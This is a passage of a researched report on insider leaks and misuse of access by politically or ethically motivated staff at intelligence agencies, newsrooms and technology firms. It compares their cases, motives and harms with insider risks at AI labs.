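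Snowden's actions are better explained by commitment to a cause than by revenge. He gave the documents to reporters, identified himself as the source, gave up a well-paid job and asked for no money. In 2015 a federal appeals court found the phone records programme unlawful, so his objection to it was not a pretext. His quarrel at work could still have affected when he acted, and the number of documents he took is harder to explain by a concern for privacy alone.

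Snowden and the NSA also disagree about whether he tried to object openly before leaking. He said he had raised his concerns with more than ten officials, while the NSA said it could find only one relevant email, in which he asked about legal authorities. As a contractor, he had weaker protection against retaliation than a government employee, so he may have seen little point in a formal complaint.

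### Nathan Laatsch

Nathan Laatsch, an IT specialist with a Top Secret clearance, had worked at the Defense Intelligence Agency since 2019. He was assigned to its Insider Threat Division, which tries to catch people who misuse their access. In March 2025 he emailed a friendly foreign government and offered it classified information. ClearanceJobs, a news site for cleared workers, identified the country as Germany, citing the Washington Post.

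He wrote in his email that he did not share the Trump administration's values and wanted to support "the values that the United States at one time stood for". ALXnow's *Alexandria man pleads guilty to providing classified information to a foreign government* reports that he attached photographs of his government identity cards with his name and face blacked out. Investigators identified him from details he had left visible.

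An FBI agent then posed as a foreign official. Laatsch copied secrets by hand at his desk, hid the notes in his socks, and on 1 May left a thumb drive with nine typed documents in a Virginia park. A week later, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. Government Employee Arrested for Attempting to Provide Classified Information* (2025), he asked for citizenship in the official's country because he did not expect things in the United States to improve. He said he was "not opposed to other compensation" but did not need money. The FBI arrested him on 29 May, when he tried to deliver more documents.

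Laatsch pleaded guilty on 26 August 2026 to transmitting national defence information to a foreign government. A judge is due to sentence him on 27 January 2027, and he could get life in prison.

The evidence of an ideological motive is unusually good, because Laatsch explained his reasons in writing before he knew anyone was investigating him. His request for citizenship makes the motive less purely ideological, but it came two months after the offer and followed from the same despair about the country's politics. The FBI agent's encouragement may have led him to hand over more than he otherwise would, but Laatsch made the first approach.

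His timing fits the idea that people act when an employer seems to abandon its values. He had worked at the agency for about six years and wrote the email within about two months of the new administration taking office. Unlike Snowden, he doesn't appear to have objected to any particular programme at his agency. There are no public reports that he first complained to a manager or an inspector general.

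### Did the mission restrain them?

Both men's grievances seem to have come from their belief in what their country stood for. Each thought the government had abandoned its principles, and each presented betraying his employer as loyalty to something higher. Working closely with people whose job was to protect secrets didn't stop either of them. Laatsch may have learned from that work how to avoid detection, since someone who helps monitor computers would know that handwritten notes leave no trace on them.

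But if commitment to the mission restrains people, those cases go unreported. Many NSA staff knew about the phone records programme and many DIA staff presumably disliked the new administration, yet very few did what Snowden and Laatsch did. Some may have stayed loyal because they believed in the work, and others because they feared prison or had a mortgage to pay. The very low known rate of espionage is consistent with all of these explanations.

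Researchers could separate the effects of security and staff commitment by comparing agencies with equally strict security but different levels of commitment. They could also survey the same employees before and after a change of government, then look at later security violations. Neither Herbig nor the British researchers had data of this kind.

### How cleared work differs from an AI lab

Before the US government grants a clearance, investigators check a person's finances, criminal record, foreign contacts and drug use, and often interview friends and neighbours. Some agencies add a polygraph. This vetting should reduce spying for money more than spying from beliefs that form later, because debts and foreign contacts are easier to detect than a future change in belief. Snowden and Laatsch, for example, both passed it. AI labs can run background checks, but they have no comparable power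 to investigate applicants.

Penalties differ just as much between cleared work and AI labs. Laatsch could spend the rest of his life in prison, while Linwei Ding received less than a year for stealing Google's chip and supercomputer designs. An AI lab employee who leaks a memo is more likely to face dismissal or a lawsuit than a criminal charge. If cleared staff faced only those risks, more of them would probably leak, so their low rate may not apply to an AI lab.

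Intelligence agencies also divide secrets into compartments, so even someone with a Top Secret clearance can see only what their job requires. Groves wanted the same at Los Alamos. Oppenheimer persuaded him to allow open discussion among the scientists, including a weekly colloquium, because they could solve problems faster if they understood the whole project. That openness helped build the bomb, but it also gave Fuchs and Hall a wider view of it. AI labs face the same trade-off when they let most engineers search a shared store of code. Compartments are less effective against the technical staff who maintain the systems, because they often need broad access, as Snowden had.

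The law also restricts what cleared people can say in public. They agree never to disclose secrets, and many must submit anything they write about their work for review before publishing it. In 1980 the Supreme Court let the government take all of a former CIA officer's earnings from a book he had published without review, although the government did not claim that the book contained secrets. DIA employees like Laatsch also may not take an active part in partisan political campaigns. They can report wrongdoing to an inspector general or to Congress's intelligence committees, but those channels are of little use to someone who thinks a government policy is lawful but wrong.

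These limits help an agency keep its secrets, but they also prevent much of the open dissent that might replace a leak. A resignation loses much of its force when the person can't explain it. Jacob Coxon told millions of people why he was leaving Anthropic, but when Rotblat left Los Alamos, he had to agree not to discuss his reasons with his colleagues. They were told that he was worried about his wife in Poland. He published his full account in 1985, four decades later.

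## Newsrooms: leaks by staff who object to coverage

Newsrooms are a good place to check whether conviction makes people leak. Like many AI lab staff, journalists often hold strong views and see their work as a mission. They also reveal other people's secrets for a living and tend to consider disclosure a virtue, whereas intelligence officers can go to prison for revealing a secret.

The Pew Research Center's *77% would choose their career all over again* reports that 72% of the 11,889 US journalists surveyed in 2022 described their industry with a negative word, yet most would still have chosen the same career. The Reuters Institute's *UK journalists in the 2020s* (2025), based on a survey of 1,130 people, found that 88% thought it very or extremely important to educate the audience and that 77% leaned left. The 77% figure depends on who counts as a centrist. Another analysis in the report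 classes 506 people as left, 387 as centre and 48 as right, which puts 54% on the left.

Professional rules also encourage disclosure. Under the code of ethics of the Society of Professional Journalists (SPJ), a US association, journalists should expose unethical conduct in journalism, "including within their organizations". The code is voluntary, and SPJ doesn't penalize journalists who break it. It doesn't specify whether exposing misconduct can include giving internal documents to a rival newsroom, so a journalist who leaks could sincerely claim to be following it.

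### The New York Times and the unaired podcast

In late December 2023, The New York Times published an article about sexual violence by Hamas during its attack on Israel on 7 October. The paper's news podcast, The Daily, planned an episode based on the article, but audio producers questioned the strength of its evidence. NPR's *Newsroom at 'New York Times' fractures over story on Hamas attacks* (2024) gives an example of what critics objected to. A man had told the Times he feared that attackers had raped his sister-in-law. After publication, he told Israeli journalists he no longer believed this, but he wouldn't give the Times the material that had changed his mind. The dispute was about the paper's reporting, not whether any sexual violence took place. In March 2024, a UN team found reasonable grounds to believe that sexual violence had occurred in several locations.

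In January 2024 The Intercept, a nonprofit news site, reported that the Times had shelved the episode during a furious internal debate. According to an Associated Press analysis carried by Newsday (2024), managers were particularly upset that someone had shared what were essentially drafts. They opened a leak inquiry and questioned several people who worked on The Daily. One employee called the inquiry a "witch hunt", according to The Daily Beast's *NY Times Hunts for Leaker After Report on Nixed Podcast Episode*. Some staff found it hypocritical because Times reporters regularly write stories based on leaks from other organisations.

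The journalists' union filed a formal grievance on 5 March. The NewsGuild of New York's *The New York Times Guild files grievance over harassment, discrimination of members* (2024) alleges that investigators singled out members of a staff group for employees of Middle Eastern and North African background, and asked them about the group's events and their own views on the paper's Middle East coverage. The union also said investigators had demanded the group's membership list, the names of colleagues who had privately raised concerns about an article, and messages from personal devices. Managers denied targeting anyone and said the inquiry was only about how internal material had reached outsiders.

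Investigators ended the inquiry in April without identifying the source. They had interviewed close to 20 people, according to Poynter, a journalism institute. Executive editor Joe Kahn told staff in a memo that investigators "did not reach a definitive conclusion" but had found gaps in how the paper handled unpublished material. A Washington Post writer soon obtained the memo.

Someone very probably misused their access to the drafts, but the motive is unknown. The Intercept could have received the same drafts from a producer who thought the article was inaccurate, a supporter of the Palestinian cause, or an employee with a grudge against the article's reporters. The first two would have acted on principle, but only the second on a political principle. The choice of The Intercept is weak evidence of motive, because anyone who wanted the drafts published would look for an outlet likely to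 publish them.

The producers' objections seem to have helped keep the episode off the air, so speaking up had at least partly worked before the leak. That doesn't quite fit the idea that people leak when nobody listens to them. But the Times still stood by the original article, which would not have satisfied someone who wanted a public correction.

If the union's account is right, investigators treated people's background and opinions as clues. That is a poor way to find a leaker when many people in a newsroom doubt an article but only some of them can open the drafts. Records of who opened or copied the files would have been more useful, though the gaps Kahn mentioned may mean that the Times lacked good ones. The union said that staff no longer felt safe raising concerns even through the proper channels. The three safety researchers dismissed by OpenAI similarly described their former colleagues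 as afraid to speak. Seven Times employees still spoke to NPR about the dispute during the inquiry, though some may have had permission.

Other journalists objected openly that spring. NBC reversed its decision to hire a former Republican Party chair after some of its best-known presenters protested on air. Uri Berliner, an NPR editor, published an essay in another outlet accusing his employer of promoting a liberal point of view. NPR suspended him, and he then resigned. Famous presenters have leverage over their employers, much as sought-after AI researchers do. A podcast producer who objects may lack that leverage and have to choose between keeping quiet and leaking.

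### Michael Prescott's memorandum at the BBC

Doubts about the Times article appealed mostly to critics of Israel, many of them on the left. The BBC leak of November 2025 helped the right instead. The former Conservative prime minister Boris Johnson said afterwards that the broadcaster had been "caught red-handed in multiple acts of leftwing bias", The Guardian reported.

Michael Prescott, a former political journalist, spent three years as an outside adviser to the committee that oversees the BBC's editorial standards. He thought managers kept dismissing the committee's research, and some time after his last meeting in June 2025 he wrote a 19-page memo to the board. He complained that a documentary had joined separate parts of Donald Trump's speech of 6 January 2021, giving the impression that Trump had directly called for violence. He also criticised the BBC's Arabic service and accused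 the corporation of "effective censorship" in its reporting on transgender issues, according to Paul and Moore of the radio station LBC.

Prescott told MPs that he had hoped to settle the matter privately. When the board's response disappointed him, he sent the memo to the broadcasting regulator, Ofcom, and the government department responsible for the media. The Telegraph had a copy about six days later. Within a week of the newspaper's first story, the BBC's director-general, Tim Davie, and its head of news, Deborah Turness, had resigned, though Davie also gave other reasons for leaving.

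Nobody appears to have established who gave the memo to The Telegraph. Prescott told MPs that he had shared it only with the board, Ofcom and the department, and had no idea who leaked it (Culture, Media and Sport Committee, *The work of the BBC*, 2025). Some suspicion fell on Robbie Gibb, a board member and friend of Prescott's who had been communications director for a Conservative prime minister. Gibb told MPs he had not known that the memo would leak. He called the suggestion that he had leaked it himself "a complete lie" when Ball asked him about it for an article in The New World.

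The timing doesn't do much to identify the source either. The leak came days after Prescott sent the memo to the regulator and the government, and days after the board discussed it. One MP said The Telegraph had reported that the memo was circulating around government departments. So the source could have been a BBC board member, a regulator, a civil servant or someone one of them had shown it to. If a civil servant leaked it, the insider acted against the government, not the BBC. The leaker may have wanted to make the BBC more impartial, weaken it before charter renewal talks with the government, or get rid of Davie.

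Prescott's own disclosures are easier to judge. He signed the memo and sent it to people with some responsibility for the BBC, so he was closer to a whistleblower than a leaker, though it is unclear whether the law would have protected him. He said that there was "no ideology at play" and that he would have complained just as much about unfairness to Kamala Harris. Caroline Daniel, the committee's other outside adviser, agreed that some of the problems were significant but thought the BBC had taken impartiality very seriously. She called the memo a personal account that did not fully reflect the research.

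At the BBC, unlike at the Times, internal objections had largely failed before the leak. The committee learned about the misleading edit in January 2025, and managers defended it in May. Samir Shah, the BBC's chair, admitted to MPs that the committee should have pursued it then. The BBC apologised for the edit only in November, after a week of newspaper coverage of the leak and some 500 complaints. Prescott said he took no pleasure in the resignations, but BBC staff who object to something in future may still conclude that leaking works.

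### What stayed secret

Both leaks exposed drafts, internal reviews and arguments between colleagues. Neither seems to have revealed a confidential source's identity, the secret that journalists feel most strongly about protecting. This could mean that people who leak for a cause still respect limits, but there are simpler explanations. The person who leaked the Times drafts may not have known any source's name, and Prescott's memo was about programmes the BBC had already broadcast. Naming a source wouldn't have helped either leaker's apparent aim. The outlets that received the material could also have removed names before publishing.

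News outlets committed to protecting their sources can still mishandle leaked documents. In 2017 the US government arrested Reality Winner, an intelligence contractor who had mailed a top-secret document to The Intercept. The Intercept (2020) acknowledged errors in handling the document and said that few events are worse for a news outlet than a source's arrest.

The UK survey gives better evidence that journalists distinguish between kinds of disclosure:

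| Practice | Never justified | Justified on occasion | Always justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using confidential business or government documents without authorisation | 15% | 78% | 7% |
| Using powerful people's personal material without permission | 20% | 77% | 3% |
| Using ordinary people's personal material without permission | 53% | 47% | 0% |
| Accepting money from sources | 94% | 6% | 0% |

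Most of these journalists would use a confidential document in some circumstances, but far fewer would expose an ordinary person's private life, and hardly any would take money from a source. Two-thirds agreed that professional standards should determine what is ethical "unless extraordinary circumstances require disregarding them". That exception could cover many more situations at an AI lab, because some staff think the circumstances are the most extraordinary in history.

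These questions concern journalists' reporting on other people. No survey appears to ask journalists whether they have leaked material about their own employer, or whether they would. *The American Journalist Under Attack* (Willnat, Weaver and Wilhoit, 2026) covers US journalists' ethics and professional norms more generally. *Whistleblowers and their faith in journalism* (Assmann, 2022) studied people who took their employers' wrongdoing to reporters, not reporters who leaked from newsrooms. *An Ethic of Advocacy* (Johnson, Bent and Dade, 2020) examined how journalists discuss leaks and found that journalists had come to advocate for leaks despite the ethical contradictions. But an employee who approves of leaks in general might still think it wrong to leak a colleague's draft.

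Researchers also can't use published cases to estimate how often newsroom staff leak. Journalists often know people at rival newsrooms, and their readers are interested in how the media works, so a quarrel at the Times is much more likely to become news than a similar quarrel at an insurance company. Newsrooms could therefore seem to have more leaks than other workplaces even if their staff leak no more often.

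### How far this applies to AI labs

The comparison works best for leaks about a lab's internal arguments. The Information's article on OpenAI's Astra model and its publication of Dario Amodei's memo to Anthropic staff resemble the newsroom cases because a reporter obtained sensitive information and nobody has publicly identified the source. The source in each of the four cases may have acted on principle, but nobody can tell without knowing who it was.

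The newsroom comparison is much weaker on harm. The BBC lost two leaders over the memo, but the text was not dangerous, and the parliamentary committee put it online a week after The Telegraph's first story, according to the encyclopedia article *2025 BBC editorial bias allegations*. Stolen model weights could do far more lasting damage. Technology firms such as Google and Microsoft, where staff have also organised petitions, are closer to AI labs in what an insider could take.

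Suppose that 100 insiders leak from a lab over many years. Ninety-nine pass on memos, each of which does $1 million of damage, and one uploads a set of weights, which does $5 billion of damage. That one leak does about 50 times as much damage as all the memos combined. A newsroom leak can also do terrible harm if it reveals a source who then goes to prison or is killed, but the harm falls mainly on the people the material identifies.

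Journalists also share a reason to protect sources, because people stop talking to reporters who expose them. AI lab staff have no such agreement about protecting model weights, since an open-source advocate would want to publish them and a safety pessimist would want to keep them secret.

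## Google, Microsoft and Twitter: activist staff and misuse of access

Large technology companies resemble AI labs more than newsrooms do. These companies employ tens of thousands of people, many of whom can open documents and tools well beyond their own team's work, and their staff have organised some of the best-known political protests in American business. Several of those protests were about AI, but the employees mostly objected to who was using it, and few thought the technology itself was dangerous.

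### Project Maven

Project Maven is a US Defense Department programme that uses AI to analyse drone footage. By May 2018, nearly 4,000 Google employees had signed an internal petition asking the company to cancel its Maven contract and rule out future military work, and about a dozen were resigning. Gizmodo (2018) called these the first known mass resignations at Google over a business decision. One employee who left said they had been "less and less impressed" with how the company treated people's concerns.

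On 1 June, Diane Greene, the head of Google's cloud business, said it would not renew the contract. *Google petition threatens Pentagon cloud contracts* (Bloomberg News, 2018) reports that more than 4,000 people had signed the petition by then. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had about 85,000 employees, so roughly one in twenty had signed. Signing and resigning were both open dissent, and neither involved misuse of access.

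But someone also leaked internal emails about the contract to reporters, including one in which a senior scientist urged colleagues not to mention AI when announcing it. Two months after Greene's announcement, The Intercept used leaked documents to reveal Dragonfly, Google's plan for a censored search engine in China. The source told The Intercept they had moral concerns about Google's part in censorship. That is fairly good evidence of motive, because the source gave this reason at the time and not as an excuse after getting caught.

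The Dragonfly leak was therefore probably ideologically motivated, and it happened at a company whose staff had just won a major concession by protesting openly. However, only a few hundred employees knew about the project, so staff could hardly have organised a petition like the one against Maven until someone told the others about it.

### The dismissals of 2019

On 25 November 2019, Google dismissed four software engineers: Rebecca Rivers, Laurence Berland, Paul Duke and Sophie Waldman. Fortune (2019) reported that the company, in an email to staff, accused them of "clear and repeated violations" of its data security policies and of opening documents outside the scope of their jobs. The four disputed this and said Google was punishing them for organising against its work with US Customs and Border Protection. More than 1,000 employees had signed a petition against that work that summer.

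Google dismissed a fifth engineer, Kathryn Spiers, a few weeks later. Part of her job was to write notifications for employees' work browsers, and she had added one telling colleagues that they had a right to organise. It appeared when they opened Google's staff guidelines or visited the website of IRI Consultants, an anti-union firm that Google had hired. Google said she had not got proper approval for the code.

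In December 2020, the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that enforces much of US labour law, filed a complaint accusing Google of illegally spying on employees who were organising and then dismissing Berland and Spiers (Fortune, 2020). Such a complaint is closer to a prosecutor's charge, which a judge must then rule on, although some headlines made it sound like a verdict. Google replied that the employees had committed "an unacceptable breach of a trusted responsibility", according to KQED's *Google Illegally Fired and Spied on Workers Who Tried to Organize*.

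Google settled with all five engineers before a judge ruled on the dispute. The agency approved a private settlement between Google and Berland in July 2021. A trial on the remaining allegations was in its third week when Fortune (2021) reported on it that September, and Google settled with the other four engineers in 2022. One of the four told Vice that documents from the case showed Google had been watching individual organisers very closely. Google did not disclose the terms and, in a statement to KTVZ, stood by its policies on protecting its systems and data.

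Whether the first four misused their access is still disputed. Google had given them the technical ability to open the documents, and the argument was over whether they had a good enough reason to do so. The alleged offences included looking at colleagues' calendars, which many office workers do every day. Someone could do this for a cause, for example to find out which managers were meeting an anti-union firm, but looking at the calendars wouldn't by itself show that motive.

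If Google was right that Spiers lacked approval, she made an unauthorised change to software that her colleagues used, as someone at xAI did to Grok's instructions. She was probably acting for a cause, workers' rights. But the message was accurate, everyone could see it, and it damaged nothing. Labour law may also have protected what she did, as the agency argued. Few people would call this sabotage, but a security team would have reason to care about the method, because an engineer with the same permissions could have sent out something harmful.

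### The Project Nimbus sit-ins

Google and Amazon provide cloud computing and AI to the Israeli government under Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract. On 16 April 2024, employees protested at Google offices in New York, Seattle and Sunnyvale, California. Alba and Love (2024) reported that the protesters in New York and California sat in for nearly ten hours and that Google dismissed 28 employees over the protests. According to National Review, police arrested at least nine people who refused to leave.

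Google dismissed about 20 more the following week. The group behind the protests, No Tech for Apartheid, put the total at about 50, which Google declined to confirm. The workers then filed a complaint with the labour board. According to Claims Journal, the complaint covered both the dismissals and employees Google had put on leave. There appear to be no public reports of a ruling.

Google said the protesters had illegally disrupted its business (The Washington Times, 2024). It did not accuse them of taking documents or changing any system. They used their building access and working time in ways Google had not allowed, but did so in full view and under their own names. The Nimbus protest was therefore open dissent that broke workplace rules. Counting it as 50 insider acts would greatly overstate how dangerous Google's workforce was.

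### Microsoft and the Azure documents

At Microsoft, staff protested openly and somebody leaked information. Israel's defence ministry is a customer of Azure, the company's cloud platform, which rents out storage and AI services. In February 2025 the Associated Press (AP) reported that the Israeli military's use of Microsoft products had soared after the Hamas attack of October 2023. The AP cited internal Microsoft data, according to a later AP report in Manila Bulletin (2025).

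In May, Microsoft (2025) reported on a review for which it had interviewed dozens of employees and hired an outside firm. It said it had found no evidence that the ministry had broken Microsoft's terms of service, or that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. But it acknowledged that it couldn't see what customers did with its software on their own servers.

On 6 August The Guardian published a much more specific allegation, from a joint investigation with +972 Magazine and another Israeli outlet. +972's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* alleges that Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit similar to the NSA, stored recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure. The reporters had 11 sources from Microsoft and Israeli intelligence, and The Guardian had leaked Microsoft documents. The documents suggested that the company's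 servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data in July, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio, though it was unclear how much belonged to Unit 8200.

Three intelligence sources said the unit had used the recordings to plan airstrikes in Gaza. Several sources also said the project had saved Israeli lives by preventing attacks. Israel's military denied that Microsoft was storing or processing data for it.

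Microsoft opened a second review on 15 August, led by the law firm Covington & Burling. Protesters set up an encampment at its headquarters that month. Seven of them then got into the office of its president, Brad Smith, and broadcast the protest live. Only two of the seven still worked for Microsoft, according to Ferra.ru's *Microsoft уволила двух сотрудников за «захват» офиса президента компании* (2025). Microsoft dismissed both for serious breaches of its policies. Like the Google employees at the Nimbus sit-ins, they had occupied an office and had not taken information. Microsoft also dismissed other protesters that year.

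On 25 September, Brad Smith (2025) told staff in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had found evidence supporting "elements" of The Guardian's reporting, including evidence about the ministry's use of AI services and of storage in the Netherlands. Microsoft had therefore disabled certain storage and AI services for a unit of the ministry. It kept its other work with Israel. A year later, protesters were still demanding that it cut its ties to the Israeli military, according to KIRO 7's *One year after protest, organizers say Microsoft still needs to cut ties* (2026).

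### Did the leak expose a breach of Microsoft's terms?

Microsoft's customer, Israel's Ministry of Defense, probably breached the company's standard terms, which prohibit using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. According to an AP report carried by SecurityWeek, Microsoft's review determined that the Israeli military was using its products to help carry out such surveillance. Microsoft president Brad Smith worded the finding more cautiously. To protect customer privacy, neither Microsoft nor its lawyers opened the ministry's files, so they never listened to a recording.

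Microsoft's final report, *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, adds that the company gave the ministry a chance to show that its use had complied with the terms. The services stayed off, which is decent evidence that Microsoft thought the ministry had broken the terms, but The Decoder noted that the contents of the data remained unexamined.

The breach strengthens the moral case for the leak. Microsoft had publicly promised not to support this kind of surveillance and had found nothing wrong in its first review. At least some of the leaked information dated from July, after that review, so whoever supplied it could reasonably have thought that another internal complaint would fail. Microsoft then acted on what the reporters found, and Smith thanked The Guardian for its work.

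That defence has limits. Smith said some of The Guardian's information came from people outside Microsoft, so the company's documents may not have been decisive by themselves. The cut-off may also have done little for the people under surveillance, because the ministry reportedly planned to move the data to a competing cloud provider. Leaked documents can also reveal confidential information unrelated to the wrongdoing. A company that promises to protect its customers' data has a legitimate reason to forbid individual staff from deciding when to break that promise.

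Smith's thanks to the newspaper gave the leaker no legal protection. US law protects certain reports to regulators, and lets people disclose trade secrets in confidence to an official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of the law. A newspaper is neither an official nor a lawyer, and a customer's breach of contract isn't necessarily illegal. A source in Europe might have a better defence, because EU rules protect some disclosures to the public, for example when someone has already reported a breach of EU data protection law and the authorities have done nothing. Nobody has publicly identified the source, so it isn't clear which country's law would apply.

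This is still a leak, and the source probably had authorised access to the documents, which would make it an insider act. Conscience is the most plausible motive, but the source could have been a Microsoft engineer, a manager with a grudge or an Israeli official who disliked storing secrets abroad. +972 Magazine reported that some people in Unit 8200 did dislike it. The case is weaker evidence of ideological leaking than the Dragonfly leak, whose source gave a reason.

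Microsoft employees can now use an internal portal to report concerns, anonymously if they wish, about what customers do with the company's technology. Some still prefer to protest in public. In June 2026 a worker at one of its Italian data centres resigned and emailed thousands of colleagues to accuse the company of complicity in genocide, according to Domani's *La protesta pro Gaza di un lavoratore Microsoft, si licenzia*.

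### Saudi Arabia's recruits at Twitter

Twitter's staff had a reputation for strong liberal politics, but the most damaging known misuse of access there served Saudi Arabia's absolute monarchy. Ahmad Abouammo joined Twitter in 2013 to manage partnerships with prominent users in the Middle East and North Africa. In June 2014, he gave a tour of the San Francisco office to a Saudi group that included Bader Binasaker, a close adviser to Mohammed bin Salman, now the crown prince.

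Binasaker wanted information about @mujtahidd, an anonymous account that accused the royal family of corruption. The appeals court's opinion in the US Supreme Court's *Joint Appendix* (2026) recounts what happened next:

- December 2014: Binasaker gives Abouammo a luxury watch in London, which Abouammo later tries to sell for $42,000. Abouammo begins looking up the account's private details.
- February 2015: Abouammo looks up @mujtahidd again, along with a second account, @HSANATT. Binasaker wires $100,000 to a Lebanese bank account in the name of Abouammo's father.
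- May 2015: Abouammo leaves Twitter.
- July 2015 and January 2016: Binasaker sends two more payments of $100,000.

In *Criminal Complaint*, the FBI agent Letitia Wu lists seven days on which Abouammo viewed the email address of a prominent critic with more than a million followers. He could also see phone numbers and IP addresses, which can help locate a user. Investigators never recovered his encrypted messages to Binasaker, so the evidence that he passed the details on was circumstantial. A jury still convicted him in 2022.

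A second employee, Ali Alzabarah, was an engineer who helped keep the site running, so he had even less reason to look at private accounts. He met Binasaker in May 2015 and then repeatedly opened the @mujtahidd account. Prosecutors alleged that he viewed the data of more than 6,000 users. He fled to Saudi Arabia with his family after Twitter questioned him that December, got a job at the crown prince's foundation, and has never stood trial.

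Abouammo's main motive was almost certainly money. He wrote to Binasaker that "we will delete evil my brother", but that was a few weeks after the first $100,000 payment, and someone being paid would want to sound enthusiastic. He also told the FBI that mounting pressure from his Saudi contacts was one reason he left Twitter. Alzabarah's motive is less certain. He was a Saudi citizen who had studied in the United States on a Saudi scholarship, so loyalty, ambition and fear are all plausible. Nothing suggests that their colleagues' politics motivated either man.

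The misuse of access at Twitter could have caused far worse harm than anything the protesters did. At Abouammo's sentencing, a woman testified that Saudi authorities had detained and tortured her brother, a humanitarian worker, over a satirical Twitter account, and that he had since disappeared. The appeals court did not link his arrest to a particular search by either employee. But anyone who gave the Saudi government a critic's phone number could have expected the critic to be treated similarly.

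Abouammo received 42 months in prison, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Twitter Employee Sentenced To 42 Months In Federal Prison*. The appeals court later ordered a new sentencing. In June 2026, the Supreme Court unanimously overturned his conviction for falsifying an invoice to mislead the FBI, in a ruling that did not concern his work for Saudi Arabia. Bloomberg Government's *Supreme Court Sides With Convicted Saudi Spy in Venue Fight* (2026) explains that prosecutors should have brought that charge in Seattle, where he created the invoice, not California.

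Like Linwei Ding at Google, both men had access that someone outside the company valued. According to Wu, neither needed private user data for his job, and Twitter restricted access to such data after Alzabarah fled. The restriction would have stopped an activist just as well as a paid agent.

Twitter also had an incident that looked much more political. In November 2017, a customer support contractor deactivated Donald Trump's account on their last day, and it stayed offline for 11 minutes. The contractor later called it a mistake. A security team worried about staff politics would probably have found this more alarming than Abouammo, a partnerships manager, talking to a Saudi official as part of his job.

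### Protesters, leakers and management

Far more people took part in open protest than are known to have misused access. The numbers below aren't directly comparable, because signing takes much less commitment than joining a sit-in and many leakers are never identified.

| Dispute | Open protest | Known or alleged misuse of access | What management did shortly before it escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
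| Google, Maven, 2018 | Over 4,000 signers, about a dozen resignations | Leaked emails, source unknown | Gave answers that disappointed objectors |
| Google, border agency and union organising, 2019 | Over 1,000 signers | Four engineers accused over documents, one over a notification | Hired IRI Consultants |
| Google, Nimbus, 2024 | About 50 dismissed or put on leave | No accusation against the protesters | Dismissed an engineer who had heckled a Google executive |
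| Microsoft, Azure, 2025 | Seven people in Smith's office, two of them current staff | At least one leak, source unknown | Announced that its review had found no breach |
| Twitter, Saudi Arabia, 2014–15 | None | Two employees | Left private data open to staff who didn't need it |

Management's conduct seems to have mattered in some of these disputes. Spiers wrote her notification after Google hired IRI, and she aimed it partly at visitors to IRI's website. Joe Lopez, one of the former employees in Smith's office, had been dismissed by Microsoft in May for interrupting its chief executive's speech. He no longer had access to the company's systems, but he still came back to protest.

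But managers act so often during a long dispute that almost any escalation will follow something that could be called a provocation. Concessions didn't reliably prevent leaks either, as in the Dragonfly case. Testing whether harsh responses cause covert acts would require comparing disputes that managers handled harshly with similar ones they handled gently, and companies don't publish the records needed for this comparison.

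Open protest has also become less effective. In 2026 Google agreed to let the US military use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". Nearly 600 employees signed a letter opposing the deal, but management didn't give way. Current and former employees told Fortune (2026) that staff had less leverage than during the Maven dispute. If people leak when open protest fails, Google should now expect more leaks than in 2018.

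In several cases the leak came before the protest, which complicates that prediction. The 600 employees signed after news of the likely Pentagon deal had leaked. Time magazine published details of Google's work for Israel's defence ministry, taken from a company document, four days before the Nimbus sit-ins. The AP's report on Microsoft's internal data came out months before the encampment. In these disputes, a few people with access revealed information that many more of their colleagues then protested against, so a security team that investigated the signatories would mostly find people who had learned the information from the news.

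## How the cases and their rates compare

The best-known insider cases at AI developers involve 17 people, counting each unidentified source as one. A jury convicted one of them, several deny wrongdoing, and nobody has publicly identified most of the others.

| Case | Act | Access misused | Motive, and how well established | Role of culture | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, OpenAI, 2026 | Alleged mishandling of information | Knowledge of models and incidents | Safety, if they misused access, which both deny | Openness to outside groups probably contributed | None known |
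| Jasmine Wang, OpenAI, 2026 | Alleged misuse of an inbox | Executive's email | Unknown; she describes an accident | No sign | None known |
| Source of the Astra story, OpenAI, 2026 | Probable leak | Model design | Unknown | Unknown | Exposed an unreleased design |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner, OpenAI, 2024 | Alleged leak | Internal document | Safety, if it was a leak, which he disputes | Possible | None known |
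| Pavel Izmailov, OpenAI, 2024 | Alleged leak | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Abdulrahman Alfozan, OpenAI, 2026 | Alleged bugging | Office building | Unknown; career and loyalty are plausible | No sign | No sign that he took weights or code |
| Employee, xAI, February 2025 | Prompt change | Grok's instructions | Unclear; xAI says they meant to help | Possible loyalty to the owner | Slanted answers, soon reversed |
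| Unknown person, xAI, May 2025 | Prompt change | Grok's instructions | Unknown; politics is plausible | Unknown | Spread a false claim |
| Xuechen Li and Jimmy Fraiture, xAI, 2025 | Alleged theft | Code and files | Career is plausible | No sign | Unknown |
| Linwei Ding, Google, 2022–23 | Theft | Chip and supercomputer designs | Money and career; well established in court | No sign | Could have helped a competitor |
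| Blake Lemoine, Google, 2022 | Leak | Unreleased chatbot | Belief that it was sentient; well established | Small | Small |
| Intern, ByteDance, 2024 | Alleged sabotage | Model training | Grievance, according to media reports; the intern denies the act | No sign | Disrupted a research project |
| Source of Dario Amodei's memo, Anthropic, 2026 | Probable leak | Staff memo | Unknown | Unknown | Embarrassment |
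| LLaMA uploader, Meta, 2023 | Leak of weights | Research copy | Unknown | Unknown | Weights beyond recall |
| Miqu uploader, Mistral's customer, 2024 | Leak of weights | Customer's copy | Unknown | Probably small | Weights beyond recall |

The next table covers staff at other employers, and Google staff whose alleged acts did not centre on AI research. In its one new case, the Department of Justice charged Samaneh and Soroor Ghandali over hundreds of Google files that they allegedly sent to an outside messaging platform and that later reached work devices at two other companies.

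| Case | Act | Access misused | Motive, and how well established | Role of culture | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuchs, Hall and Seborer, Los Alamos | Espionage | Bomb research | Political belief; very probable | Small | Severe for Fuchs, unclear for Seborer |
| Greenglass, Los Alamos | Espionage | Bomb parts | Belief, family and money | Small | Serious |
| Snowden, NSA | Leak | Secret documents | Cause; fairly well established | Belief in the mission | Disputed; exposed an unlawful programme |
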